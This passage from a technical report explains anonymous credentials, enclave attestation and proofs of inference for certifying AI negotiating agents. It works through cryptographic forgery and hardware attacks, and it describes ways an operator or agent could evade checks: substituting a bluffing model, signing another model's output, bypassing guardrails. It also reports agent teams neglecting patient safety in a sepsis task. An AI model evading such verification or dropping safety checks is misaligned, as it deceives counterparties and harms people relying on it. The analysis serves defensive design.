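Blind issuance also prevents a thief who copies the issuer's database from presenting the credentials. The thief gets A, e and the attributes, but a presentation also requires x and b. Kalos and Bernstein call this property key binding. An operator that wants to use one key for several credentials must use x, because b is new for every request.

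Two credentials must never share the same e. Suppose the issuer signed spending limits directly as numbers and gave one firm two credentials with the same e, the first with a limit of €50,000 and the second with a limit of €20,000. The firm could square the first signature and divide the result by the second to get a valid signature on a limit of 2 × €50,000 − €20,000 = €80,000. Deriving e from a hash of B prevents this, because different credentials then get different values of e.

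### Showing the credential

If the instance showed A and e to the port, the port would recognise them on the next visit, so the instance disguises them differently each time. In this example, it reveals the three attributes and hides x and b.

1. The port sends a fresh random number.
2. The instance writes a presentation header that contains this number, the port's name and its own message, such as the terms of a booking.
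3. It picks random numbers r1 and r2 and computes D = B^r2, A′ = A^(r1 × r2) and B′ = D^r1 / A′^e.
4. It begins a Schnorr-type proof that it knows r1 and e for which B′ = D^r1 / A′^e, and that it knows r3 = 1/r2, x and b for which P × Q^d × H1^version × H2^class × H3^expiry = D^r3 / (H4^x × H5^b).
5. It computes the challenge c as a hash of the revealed attributes, A′, B′, D, d, the opening moves of the proof and the presentation header. It then computes its responses and sends everything except the opening moves.
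6. The port works out the opening moves from the responses, checks that they hash to c, and checks that pair(A′, W) = pair(B′, h).

The pairing check is equivalent to A′^k = B′. A valid signature passes because A^k = B / A^e, and raising both sides to the power r1 × r2 gives A′^k = B′. To hide an attribute as well, the instance moves that attribute's element to the right-hand side of the second equation in step 4, with x and b.

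If someone changed the price in the booking from €40,000 to €4,000, the port would compute a different c and reject the presentation. Looker and colleagues compare this use of the header to a group signature, in which the group is everyone who holds a credential from the same issuer.

The following toy calculation replaces each group element with its exponent, modulo 101, so multiplying elements becomes adding numbers, and raising to a power becomes multiplying. It is insecure because anyone can divide. P has exponent 1, H4 has exponent 3, and the only signed value is x = 20. The issuer's secret is k = 7, e = 5, and the combined blinding factor r1 × r2 is 10.

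| Value | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 + 3 × 20 | 61 |
| A | 61 / (7 + 5) | 64 |
| Check of the signature | 64 × 12 = 768 | 61, equal to B |
| A′ | 64 × 10 = 640 | 34 |
| B′ | 610 − 34 × 5 = 610 − 170 | 36 |
| The port's pairing check | 7 × 34 = 238 | 36, equal to B′ |

The port sees 34 and 36, but not 64 or 5. In a real group it also doesn't know k, and the pairing multiplies by 7 in the exponent.

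For the Schnorr part, let r1 = 5 and r2 = 2, so that D = 61 × 2, which leaves 21, and r3 = 1/2, which is 51 because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves 1. The instance picks a random mask for each secret: 8 for e, 3 for r1, 9 for r3 and 6 for x. Its opening moves are 34 × 8 + 21 × 3, which leaves 32, and 21 × 9 + 3 × 6, which leaves 5. If the challenge is 2, the responses are 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 for e, 3 − 2 × 5 = 94 for r1, 9 − 2 × 51 = 8 for r3 and 6 + 2 × 20 = 46 for x. The port computes 2 × 36 + 34 × 18 + 21 × 94, which leaves 32, and 2 × 1 + 21 × 8 + 3 × 46, which leaves 5, and both results match the opening moves.

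### Why a forger fails

Suppose a prover could answer two different challenges after the same opening moves. As in Schnorr's proof, subtracting the two sets of responses gives the hidden numbers e, r1, r3, x and b. From these anyone can undo the disguise and compute A and B. The pairing check guarantees that A′^k = B′, and substituting the hidden numbers turns this into A^(k + e) = B. The prover must therefore have had a valid signature on exactly the attributes it showed, which it either received from the issuer or forged.

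This argument fails if A′ is the identity element, which has exponent 0. Then 7 × 0 = 0 and the pairing check passes whatever k is. A prover without a credential could set both A′ and B′ to the identity, choose r1 = 0, and complete the rest of the proof for any licence class. Looker and colleagues require verifiers to reject the identity and to check that every element belongs to the right group. A port that skipped these checks to save time could accept provers who have no credential.

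Tessaro and Zhu showed that forging a signature is at least as hard as the q-strong Diffie–Hellman problem. In that problem, an attacker receives g, g^k, g^(k²) and so on up to g^(k^q), and must find a number c and the value g^(1/(k + c)). Their proof uses a simulated issuer that does not know k. The simulated issuer fixes the values e1 to eq in advance and constructs the public elements from the product (k + e1) × … × (k + eq). It can then divide by any of these factors, which lets it sign q credentials. If a forger uses a new e, the division leaves a remainder, which the simulated issuer can use to solve the problem.

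The security proof is hardest when a forger reuses the e of a genuine credential with different attributes. BBS+ handles this case by adding a third element, a random number, to each signature. Tessaro and Zhu's proof does not need this number, but it guarantees less as the issuer signs more credentials. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (Chairattana-Apirom, Hofheinz and Tessaro, 2025) notes that BBS+ has a proof without this loss.

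Part of the dependence on q reflects real attacks. *On the Concrete Security of BBS/BBS+ Signatures* (Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro, 2025) describes attacks that recover the issuer's key with less work when the attacker has many signatures. These attacks also work when e is computed by a hash instead of chosen at random, a change that Looker and colleagues had expected to block some of the best attacks. At best, the attacker's work falls by a factor of about the square root of the number of signatures. If the issuer renewed 10,000 credentials daily for a year and an attacker collected all 3.65 million, the attacker's work would fall by a factor of up to about 1,900, or 11 bits. Looker and colleagues put the strength of the curve at about 117 bits in one place and about 126 in another, so the attack remains impractical. An issuer that expects to sign billions of credentials should still change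 its key periodically or use a larger curve.

### Why the port learns nothing more

In the toy calculation, suppose another instance has x = 30 and e = 9. Its B is 91 and its A is 91/16, which is 12 modulo 101. If this instance picks r1 = 74 and r2 = 8, it shows the same values as the first instance, A′ = 34, B′ = 36 and D = 21. Every credential has exactly one pair of blinding numbers that gives these three values, and all the pairs are equally likely, so the values fit every instance equally well.

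The responses reveal nothing either, because each one contains a fresh random mask. In an interactive version of the proof, someone who knew k but had no credential could produce identical conversations. They would pick A′ and D at random, set B′ = A′^k, and compute the Schnorr part backwards from a chosen challenge.

Even an issuer that keeps a record of every A and e it has issued can't match a presentation to its records. This improves on batches of single-use certificates, where the issuer can link every deal. The protection holds even against unlimited computing power, including a future quantum computer, although such a computer could forge new credentials.

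These guarantees cover only the proof itself. The attributes, the headers, the network address and the message can still identify an instance.

### Adding an opener

With the steps so far, nobody can trace a presentation to its maker. Boneh and colleagues found a compact way to add the encrypted identifier that an opener needs to trace it. In their scheme, a member's key is a pair of the same kind as a BBS signature without attributes, and the identifier is the pair's element A. The opener has two secret numbers, z1 and z2, and publishes elements u, v and f for which u^z1 = v^z2 = f.

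To sign, the member picks random numbers α and β and sends u^α, v^β and A × f^(α + β). A proof with five equations shows that the A in the third value belongs to a valid key. The opener raises u^α to the power z1 and v^β to the power z2, which gives f^α and f^β. It divides the third value by both to recover A, then looks A up in a list of members.

Two changes to the 2004 scheme would suit the freight firms. First, they could use ElGamal encryption, a standard method that needs only two elements. Boneh and colleagues used three because the pairing breaks ElGamal on some curves, but there is no known way to use the pairing like this on BLS12-381. Second, they could derive each instance's identifier from its own secret, x. In the 2004 scheme, the issuer generates every member's key and could frame any of them. With blind issuance, only the instance knows x, and its identifier can be I = G^x,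 where G is another public element. When it joins, the instance gives I to a register with a proof that I contains the same x as the commitment C, and its operator signs the entry.

The opener has a secret z and publishes Z = G^z. In each presentation, the instance picks a random t and adds an encryption of its identifier I, made up of E1 = G^t and E2 = I × Z^t. It extends the Schnorr proof to show that it knows t and that the x in I is the x in the credential. The proof uses one response for x in both places, so an instance can't pass the port's check if it encrypts another instance's identifier. The challenge c must also cover E1 and E2.

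Suppose one of B's instances books a slot that nobody uses, and the port complains. Opening then takes four steps.

1. The port sends the opener the complete presentation, including the message.
2. The opener checks that the presentation is valid.
3. It computes E2 / E1^z, which equals I.
4. It finds I in the register and learns that the instance belongs to firm B.

The opener never learns x, so it can't sign as the instance, and it needs to tell the port only the firm's name.

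B needs evidence for the accusation, since a corrupt or careless opener might have picked the wrong entry. The opener therefore proves, without revealing z, that the same z satisfies both Z = G^z and E2 / I = E1^z. Publishing z would also let anyone check the result, but it would let them open every other presentation too. To make the proof, the opener picks a random w and computes G^w and E1^w. It hashes these and the rest of the statement to get a challenge c, and responds with s = w + cz. B checks that G^s = G^w × Z^c and that E1^s = E1^w × (E2 / I)^c.

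In the toy example, let G have exponent 1, z = 9 and t = 4. The instance with x = 20 sends E1 = 4 and E2 = 20 + 9 × 4 = 56, and the opener recovers 56 − 9 × 4 = 20. To prove this result, the opener picks w = 5 and shows 5 and 4 × 5 = 20. For the challenge 2, it answers 5 + 2 × 9 = 23. The first check holds because 23 = 5 + 2 × 9, and the second holds because 4 × 23 and 20 + 2 × (56 − 20) both equal 92. If the opener blamed the instance with x = 30, the right-hand side of the second check would be 20 + 2 × (56 − 30) = 72, and the check would fail.

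Both proofs concern linear relations between exponents. Orrù and Yun are standardising proofs of this type, and their examples include ElGamal encryption. However, the BBS draft has no opener, and Looker and colleagues want a peer-reviewed security analysis for any extension, so the combined scheme would need one before anyone relied on it.

The analysis would have to cover altered presentations that someone submits with a complaint. Boneh and colleagues proved anonymity only against an attacker who can't get signatures opened, because they thought access to the opener would probably be tightly controlled. An altered copy should fail the opener's check in step 2, because the hash covers the encryption, but their 2004 proof does not establish this. The designer needs either encryption that stays secure when attackers can request openings or an opener that answers very few requests. Even a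 fully secure scheme can't stop the opener from tracing deals that nobody has complained about.

### Sizes and speed

On BLS12-381, an element of the first group takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32. A presentation contains three group elements (A′, B′ and D), four numbers (the challenge c and the responses for e, r1 and r3), and one more response for each hidden value. Its size is therefore 3 × 48 + 4 × 32 = 272 bytes, plus 32 for each hidden value. With blind issuance there are always at least two hidden values, x and b.

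| Item | Group elements | Numbers | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a credential: C and its proof | 1 | 3 | 144 |
| Signature (A, e) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Presentation that reveals all three attributes | 3 | 6 | 336 |
| Presentation that hides all three attributes | 3 | 9 | 432 |
| Addition for the opener: E1, E2 and a response for t | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| Opener's proof, without the identifier | 0 | 2 | 64 |

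A traceable presentation that reveals all three attributes therefore takes 464 bytes, whether the group has 10,000 members or ten million. The encoding in Kalos and Bernstein's draft adds 32 bytes of length fields and 8 bytes for each revealed attribute. The attributes themselves and the message take additional space. The group signature of Boneh and colleagues also had three elements and six numbers, but took only 192 bytes on the smaller curves used in 2004, which offered much less security.

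Tessaro and Zhu designed a shorter presentation that would save 80 bytes by using two elements instead of three and one fewer number. It turned out to depend on a less standard assumption when the holder reveals only some of the attributes, so the draft uses the longer proof.

To check a presentation of this credential, the port computes 11 exponentiations in the first group and two pairings. The opener's part adds five exponentiations. On one core of a current server, a fast library takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond per exponentiation and between half a millisecond and one millisecond per pairing. A check therefore takes roughly two to three milliseconds without the opener's part and about half a millisecond more with it. If all 10,000 instances presented their credentials once a minute, the port would have about 167 checks a second, which one core could handle.

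A busy port can also combine the pairing checks of many presentations. It raises each A′ and B′ to a random power, multiplies the results, and computes only two pairings for the whole batch. This works because every instance proves membership under the same issuer key. The instance computes no pairings. If it has stored B, it computes nine exponentiations, which take about a millisecond.

### Reused numbers and rare attributes

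If the port ever repeats a random number, an eavesdropper can replay the presentation the agent first sent in response to it. The eavesdropper can't change the message, but replaying it could duplicate a €40,000 booking.

A fresh number does not prevent an unlicensed agent from relaying another agent's answer if the header leaves out the verifier's name. The unlicensed agent could contact the port, receive a random number, and then open a negotiation with one of A's instances, sending the port's number as its own. If it forwarded the instance's answer, the port would accept it as certified. If A's instance writes its apparent counterparty's name in the header, the port finds the wrong name and refuses.

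If an operator restores an instance from a saved copy and it reuses its masks and blinding numbers, it can reveal its whole credential, as the toy numbers show. The port sends a new random number, and the challenge changes from 2 to 3. The response for x rises from 46 to 6 + 3 × 20 = 66, and the difference is x = 20. The response for e rises from 18 to 23, so e = 5, and the same subtraction gives r1 = 5 and r3 = 51. The port can now remove the blinding factor of 10 from A′ = 34 to recover A = 64, which completes the credential and lets it pose as the instance anywhere. Each cloned or restored copy therefore has to draw fresh randomness before it signs anything.

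Rare attributes can identify an instance even when all the random numbers are fresh. Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 instances run an older model version, 2% have a licence for dangerous goods, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over 30 days. If these attributes are independent, the expected number of instances with the older version, the licence and a given expiry date is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 / 30, or about a third. An instance that reveals this combination is probably the only one that has it. The port can then use the combination as a serial number, and the zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this.

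Hiding an attribute does not always solve this, because the port can work out the number of hidden values from the length of the proof. If only the instances with a dangerous-goods licence have a fourth attribute, their presentations are 32 bytes longer than everyone else's. Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers pad all credentials to the same number of attributes and keep the attributes in the same order. The header must also be common to many holders, because an instance can't hide it.

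The instance can prove that its credential has not expired without revealing the expiry date. Kalos and Bernstein's draft lets the instance show a fresh commitment to a hidden attribute and prove that the commitment contains the signed value, which adds 80 bytes. A separate proof can then show that the committed value meets a condition. *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format with room for such proofs.

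To show that a licence is still valid, the instance could subtract today's date from the committed expiry date, commit to each of the nine binary digits of the result, and prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up that result. Nine digits cover up to 511 days. An expired licence would give a negative result, which in modular arithmetic becomes a number far too large for nine digits. The issuer has to sign the date as a plain number, because the draft's usual method of hashing each attribute destroys the order of dates.

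A simple proof of this kind adds more than a kilobyte, several times the size of the presentation. Giving all 10,000 licences the same expiry date avoids this extra data, because an instance can then show the date without identifying itself.

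## Checking that the key holder runs the certified model

When the port accepts a presentation, it knows that somebody with a licensed key took part in the exchange. It wants to conclude that it is dealing with the certified model, and that the model will act as it did when the certifier examined it. Five things have to be true for that:

1. An instance holds the key, and not a person or a script with a stolen copy.
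2. That instance runs the certified weights.
3. Those weights produced the message that came with the presentation.
4. The instance has the prompt and tools that the certifier approved.
5. The instance will behave as the model behaved in the certifier's tests.

Any of these can fail even when the ones before it hold. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that an agent with a valid certificate can run any model internally and sign the output, and every signature check will pass. Firm B could use a smaller model to save money, or one it has retrained to bluff about rival offers, and the port would receive the same kind of proof.

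### Enrolling an instance

To establish the first two points, the issuer usually inspects the instance's machine before issuing a credential. This inspection relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor meant to shield code and keys even from the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing hashes of the enclave's software, called measurements, and a short field that the software can fill with any data.

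Many machines accumulate the measurements in a register. Each time the machine loads a component, it replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new component. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they were loaded, so B can't load an unapproved program first and erase the trace afterwards.

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation separates the machine that produces the evidence, the party that compares it with known good values, and the party that relies on the verdict. In the freight example, these are B's server, the issuer and the port. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this architecture to agents.

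1. The certifier publishes the hash of the weights and the hash of the program that loads and runs them.
2. B starts the program in an enclave, and the processor measures it. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the measurements.
3. The issuer sends a fresh random number.
4. Inside the enclave, the program picks the instance's secret x and the blinding number b. It computes the commitment C for the credential and the identifier I for the opener's register.
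5. The program puts a hash of the random number, C and I into the free field, and the processor signs the report.
6. The issuer checks that the processor's key has a valid certificate from the manufacturer, that the measurements match the published hashes, and that the free field contains the right hash.
7. The issuer signs C together with the attributes, as in ordinary blind issuance, and returns the credential.

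Step 5 ties the key to the model. Without it, B could send an honest enclave's report with a commitment made on a laptop. The secret x stays in the enclave because the measured program has no function that exports it. The certifier can confirm this by reading the code before publishing its hash.

The port never sees the report. This protects privacy, because the key that signs a report can identify the chip, a problem Intel designed EPID to avoid. It also means the issuer judges the hardware for everyone. The AI company Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for its own servers, where a key server ultimately determines whether an environment is trusted. Anthropic is also exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. The freight firms could likewise ask for a second body to check each report before the issuer signs.

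Standard attestation covers the software that a machine starts up with, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do the engineering needed to measure the model file as well. Without that measurement, a report shows only that B runs the approved program, not which model it runs. Large models also run mostly on graphics processors, outside the main processor's enclave. The graphics processor therefore needs its own protected mode and its own report, and the program has to check that this report comes from the machine it is running on.

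Sokolov tried the main checks on a software emulation of a security chip. A correct state with a fresh random number passed. When he changed the value representing the model, the signature remained valid but the measurements no longer matched. An old report failed against a new random number, and so did a valid report accompanied by a forged record of what the agent had done. The model value was a placeholder, not a hash of real weights, and an emulator has no physical protection. The experiment therefore tested the protocol's logic but not the hardware's resistance to attack.

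### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves using second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for comparable equipment was about $170,000. The attack worked on current Intel and AMD server processors.

| What they obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|
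| The key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel machine rated fully trusted and up to date | Forged reports for both of Intel's enclave technologies, SGX and TDX, with no enclave running |
| Those forged Intel reports, plus a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer | Work on an unprotected graphics processor that passed NVIDIA's attestation |
| Signing keys from a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | Signatures in that program's name |
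| A private key from an enclave in the Secret blockchain network | The master key that all the network's validating machines share |

With the first of these keys, firm B could forge reports claiming that the certified weights were running in an enclave, generate x on an ordinary computer, and receive a genuine credential for any model it liked, as often as the issuer allowed. The AMD result poses a different danger, because a thief who recovers one honest instance's x and the rest of its credential doesn't need to forge a report. The Secret network relied on a shared key, so one broken machine exposed everyone.

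Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. They designed these enclaves for data centres whose owner keeps the machines physically secure. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use them so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. The freight scheme does the same if B keeps the servers in its own building, because B is the party the port doesn't want to have to trust. Intel has indicated that no update can correct the underlying weakness in its current processors.

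After the disclosure, some projects began to check where the hardware is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assurance that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. A stricter policy accepts only individually listed processors in places known to be secure. Either would help if B rented its servers from a cloud company, because B's staff could not then reach the machines. But the port would have to trust the cloud company, and an operator with its own servers would have to move or accept a lower class of licence.

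*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root seed behind their attestation keys. The attack uses only software, so a guarded building would not stop a dishonest host. AMD had introduced a separate attestation key for each firmware version so that a machine with old, flawed firmware could not pass as an updated one. Anyone with the root seed can derive the newer keys too, so a report that shows current firmware is no longer good evidence that the machine runs it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also lists the attacks BadRAM and Battering RAM, presented at a leading security conference in 2025 and 2026.

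Anonymity makes these failures harder to correct, because once the issuer has accepted a forged report, presentations of the resulting credential look like everyone else's. The issuer should record which chip supported each credential, so that it can cancel all the credentials from a compromised chip or processor generation. It should also limit how many credentials one chip can obtain. Neither measure requires revealing anything about the hardware to the port.

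### An enclave that signs for another model

Even perfect hardware leaves a loophole in the third point. Suppose the measured program loads the certified weights, creates x, and offers a function that signs any text it receives. B can then run its bluffing model on another server and send each message to the enclave for a signature, without ever running the certified model. The issuer's checks all pass because the enclave's contents match what B declared.

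The remedy is to certify only programs that sign their own output. The program runs the weights and puts a hash of the resulting text in the presentation header with the port's random number. It has no other way to make a presentation, so B can't replace the text without invalidating the proof. The program should also sign only one answer for each random number. Otherwise B could generate fifty answers and send the one in which the model happened to bluff.

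B can still instruct the certified model to repeat, word for word, a sentence that another model wrote, and the output will really come from the certified weights. A fixed prompt template, enforced by the measured program, would block the simplest version of this attack. But a negotiator has to read outside text, such as price lists and customers' emails, and B can put its other model's advice there. An entry reading "offer €38,000 and mention a rival bid" could come from ordinary pricing software. With output binding, the port therefore knows that the certified model had a chance to refuse. How useful this is depends on whether the certifier tested the model's willingness to pass on false statements.

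Some designs leave the model outside the enclave. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave called the agent's model, GPT-5.1, over the internet. The attested code specifies which service it calls and can check that the service is genuine, but which model the service runs has to be taken on trust. This arrangement is realistic for a firm that rents its model from a developer, but it establishes much less than the port needs.

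### Proofs of inference

A second approach is to prove the computation itself, without relying on an enclave. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider committing to a model and then proving that each response came from it. The commitment can be the same for all 10,000 instances, so it does not identify any of them.

Checking such a proof takes much less computation than repeating the original work, because the verifier can test large calculations at random points. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, is C. Computing A × B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers v and check whether A × (B × v) equals C × v, which takes about three million.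 In arithmetic modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks that cover every layer of the model.

With modular arithmetic, a prover could exploit overflow to pass off a false calculation. Modulo 101, for example, a sum of 162 is indistinguishable from 61. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by bounding every intermediate value so that none can exceed the modulus, which is about two billion. It also replaces the model's usual floating-point arithmetic with exact whole numbers, because floating-point results can change with the hardware and the number of requests it processes together.

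The computation needed to prove which model ran has fallen quickly but is still high. Zhou (March 2026) puts the proving time at about 120 seconds per interaction and cites a design by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, which treats an agent's program as its identity and proves that this program ran. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. By November 2026, Solberg's Sable could prove 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Anthropic's FlashProve, released the same month, handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*,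 gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

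FlashProve's nine seconds is an average. At the speed Solberg reports, a full batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, so a single negotiator would wait longer than nine seconds for its proof.

At 120 seconds per message, proofs for a twenty-message negotiation would take 40 minutes, so proving only the final confirmation is more reasonable. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is trivial compared with a €40,000 booking. But if each of the 10,000 instances made one booking a day, the port would receive about 1.4 terabytes of Sable proofs each day and spend 19 seconds of processor time on each proof.

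The port could also have each instance commit to its input when it signs a message, and later demand a proof for one message in a hundred, chosen at random. An instance that used the wrong model for 200 messages would have a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of escaping detection. These checks would probably catch someone who cheats regularly but miss someone who cheats once on a valuable deal.

A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stopped. A FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as a shorter reply. B's instance might write "We accept €40,000 if you waive the storage fee",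 and B could deliver only the first three words with a valid proof. The port can detect the cut if the instance also signs its complete output inside an enclave.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, which is a serious drawback for proprietary models. Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the freight firms would reach with two proofs per instance. He intends the present version for open-weight models and auditors. His whole-number version of the model also differs from the original. Their first choices of token agree at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, though two related models stay within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The certifier would therefore have to examine the whole-number version, since the proof is about that model.

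Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the server commit to all the intermediate values and reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12, but any one check could miss values the server altered elsewhere.

Zhou suggests rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers. If a substitute model gives a visibly different answer to a fraction p of requests, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)^n. After 50 passed checks, an auditor can be 99% confident that p is below about 9%, and after 200 that it is below 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the operator can't recognise the test requests, so the auditor should pick them from real deals afterwards. It also assumes that the certified model gives the same answer when a request is rerun. In Zhou's tests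 of nine models, the average share of characters that matched between two runs of the same model ranged from 17% to 99%, and a simple comparison would wrongly flag models at the lower end as substitutes.

A proof of inference doesn't show who ran the model, so the instance also has to present its credential over the same message. Combining the two is worthwhile for large deals, because an attacker would need both to extract keys from an enclave by attacking the processor and to forge a proof by exploiting a flaw in the proof software.

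### Prompts, tools and guardrails

The fourth point, the approved configuration, is harder to verify at enrolment because agents gain new tools while they run. Suppose the certifier approves B's negotiator with a price calculator and a booking form, and B later connects it to a payment system. The weights and the program are unchanged, so the original attestation still looks correct. Zhou raises this objection to both *Binding Agent ID* and enclaves.

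Zhou proposes a manifest that lists each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. The certificate contains a hash of the manifest, and the agent loses access if the hash of its current tools differs. Changes to the agent's memory or conversation don't affect the hash, so the agent can keep working normally. For tools whose code is secret, the manifest covers only a public description. The supplier of a closed pricing tool could therefore change what the tool does without changing the hash.

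In the freight scheme, the manifest hash could be another signed attribute. Before each presentation, the measured program would compare it with the tools connected, since B can't be trusted to report them. Like any rare attribute, the hash of an unusual set of tools should stay hidden from the port. The instance could instead prove that the hash is on the certifier's approved list, or the certifier could give many configurations the same licence class.

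Prompts raise the same conflict between checking and secrecy. B's instructions may contain its lowest acceptable price, so it won't show them to the port. The measured program could enforce an approved template but let the prices vary. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead uses cryptographic proofs meant to let clients check the model, its numerical precision and its hidden prompt without seeing the prompt. The proofs take up 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor can check one in about 10 milliseconds.

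An operator might prefer to keep the agent private and attest only a guardrail. In Jin and colleagues' design, the processor measures the guardrail and its surrounding program, which then load the developer's private agent as an unmeasured input. Responses took 34% longer on average than without an enclave, and producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without it. The check caught all simulated tampering with the guardrail code, the attestation and the response.

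Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety. It shows that the guardrail ran, but the content filter they used as a guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe text, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail's code has to be public for users to recognise its hash, which lets a dishonest developer test outputs against it until harmful ones get through. An agent that can run commands might also exploit a flaw in the surrounding program and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other text that the enclave can't execute.

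### Certified agents in teams

The fifth point is a prediction, and no measurement of the present state can prove it. The same weights can give different answers to the same question. The certifier can only test a sample of situations and infer that the model will behave similarly in others. This inference is weakest when the certifier tests one agent and the operator deploys a team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

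No agent could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A certifier could not have predicted a team's result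 from the single agent's score or from the same model's gap on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the recommender gap less well, consistently accounting for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

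The freight firms could easily build such a team. Suppose one of B's instances reads a cargo list, a second books the slot and a third files the dangerous-goods declaration. Each does its job correctly, but none checks that the declaration matches the cargo. The port receives valid presentations from certified instances, perhaps without knowing that they work together. Unlinkability makes this worse because the port can't easily connect the three messages and compare them.

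Proofs of inference would not expose the problem either, because each instance ran the certified model on the input it received. Zhou adds that one agent whose computation nobody can verify undermines the evidence for every agent after it. Those agents can prove that they processed their input faithfully, but not that the input was sound.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it brought every model within a few points of that level except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

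A certifier could therefore license a team as a unit and include its roles, its safety lead and its specification in the approved manifest. A coordinating program in an enclave could check that the team still has that structure before any member makes a presentation. The certifier would have to test the team on freight work, though, because the results varied so much between two tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and every team used a single model throughout. Their experiments also covered only agents that were trying to cooperate, whereas A's, B's and C's instances may run the same model but would negotiate for firms with conflicting goals.

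## The precedent of anonymous attestation in processors

Intel has already run something close to the freight firms' scheme. Its Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) technology let a processor prove that a genuine Intel chip was running a particular program without revealing which chip it was. Intel said that billions of devices had EPID. In April 2025 it closed the service that checked these proofs for SGX, its enclave technology.

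### Direct anonymous attestation

EPID grew out of work on the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and helps a computer prove what it is running. If each chip showed its own certificate, every service it used could track its owner. An early solution put an intermediary between the chip and the service. The intermediary had to be online for every transaction, yet as secure as an authority that normally stays offline. If the intermediary shared its records with a service, the two could identify the chip.

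*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the intermediary, and the industry body that specifies TPMs adopted the scheme. The TPM picks a secret x, an issuer signs x without seeing it, and the TPM later proves in zero knowledge that it holds such a signature. With each proof, the TPM sends a group element R and a tag K = R^x, and proves that the tag uses the same x that the issuer signed.

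The choice of R determines how much privacy the chip has. If the chip picks R at random each time, nobody can link its tags. If R is a hash of the verifier's name, the chip shows that verifier the same tag on every visit, which makes the tag a scope pseudonym.

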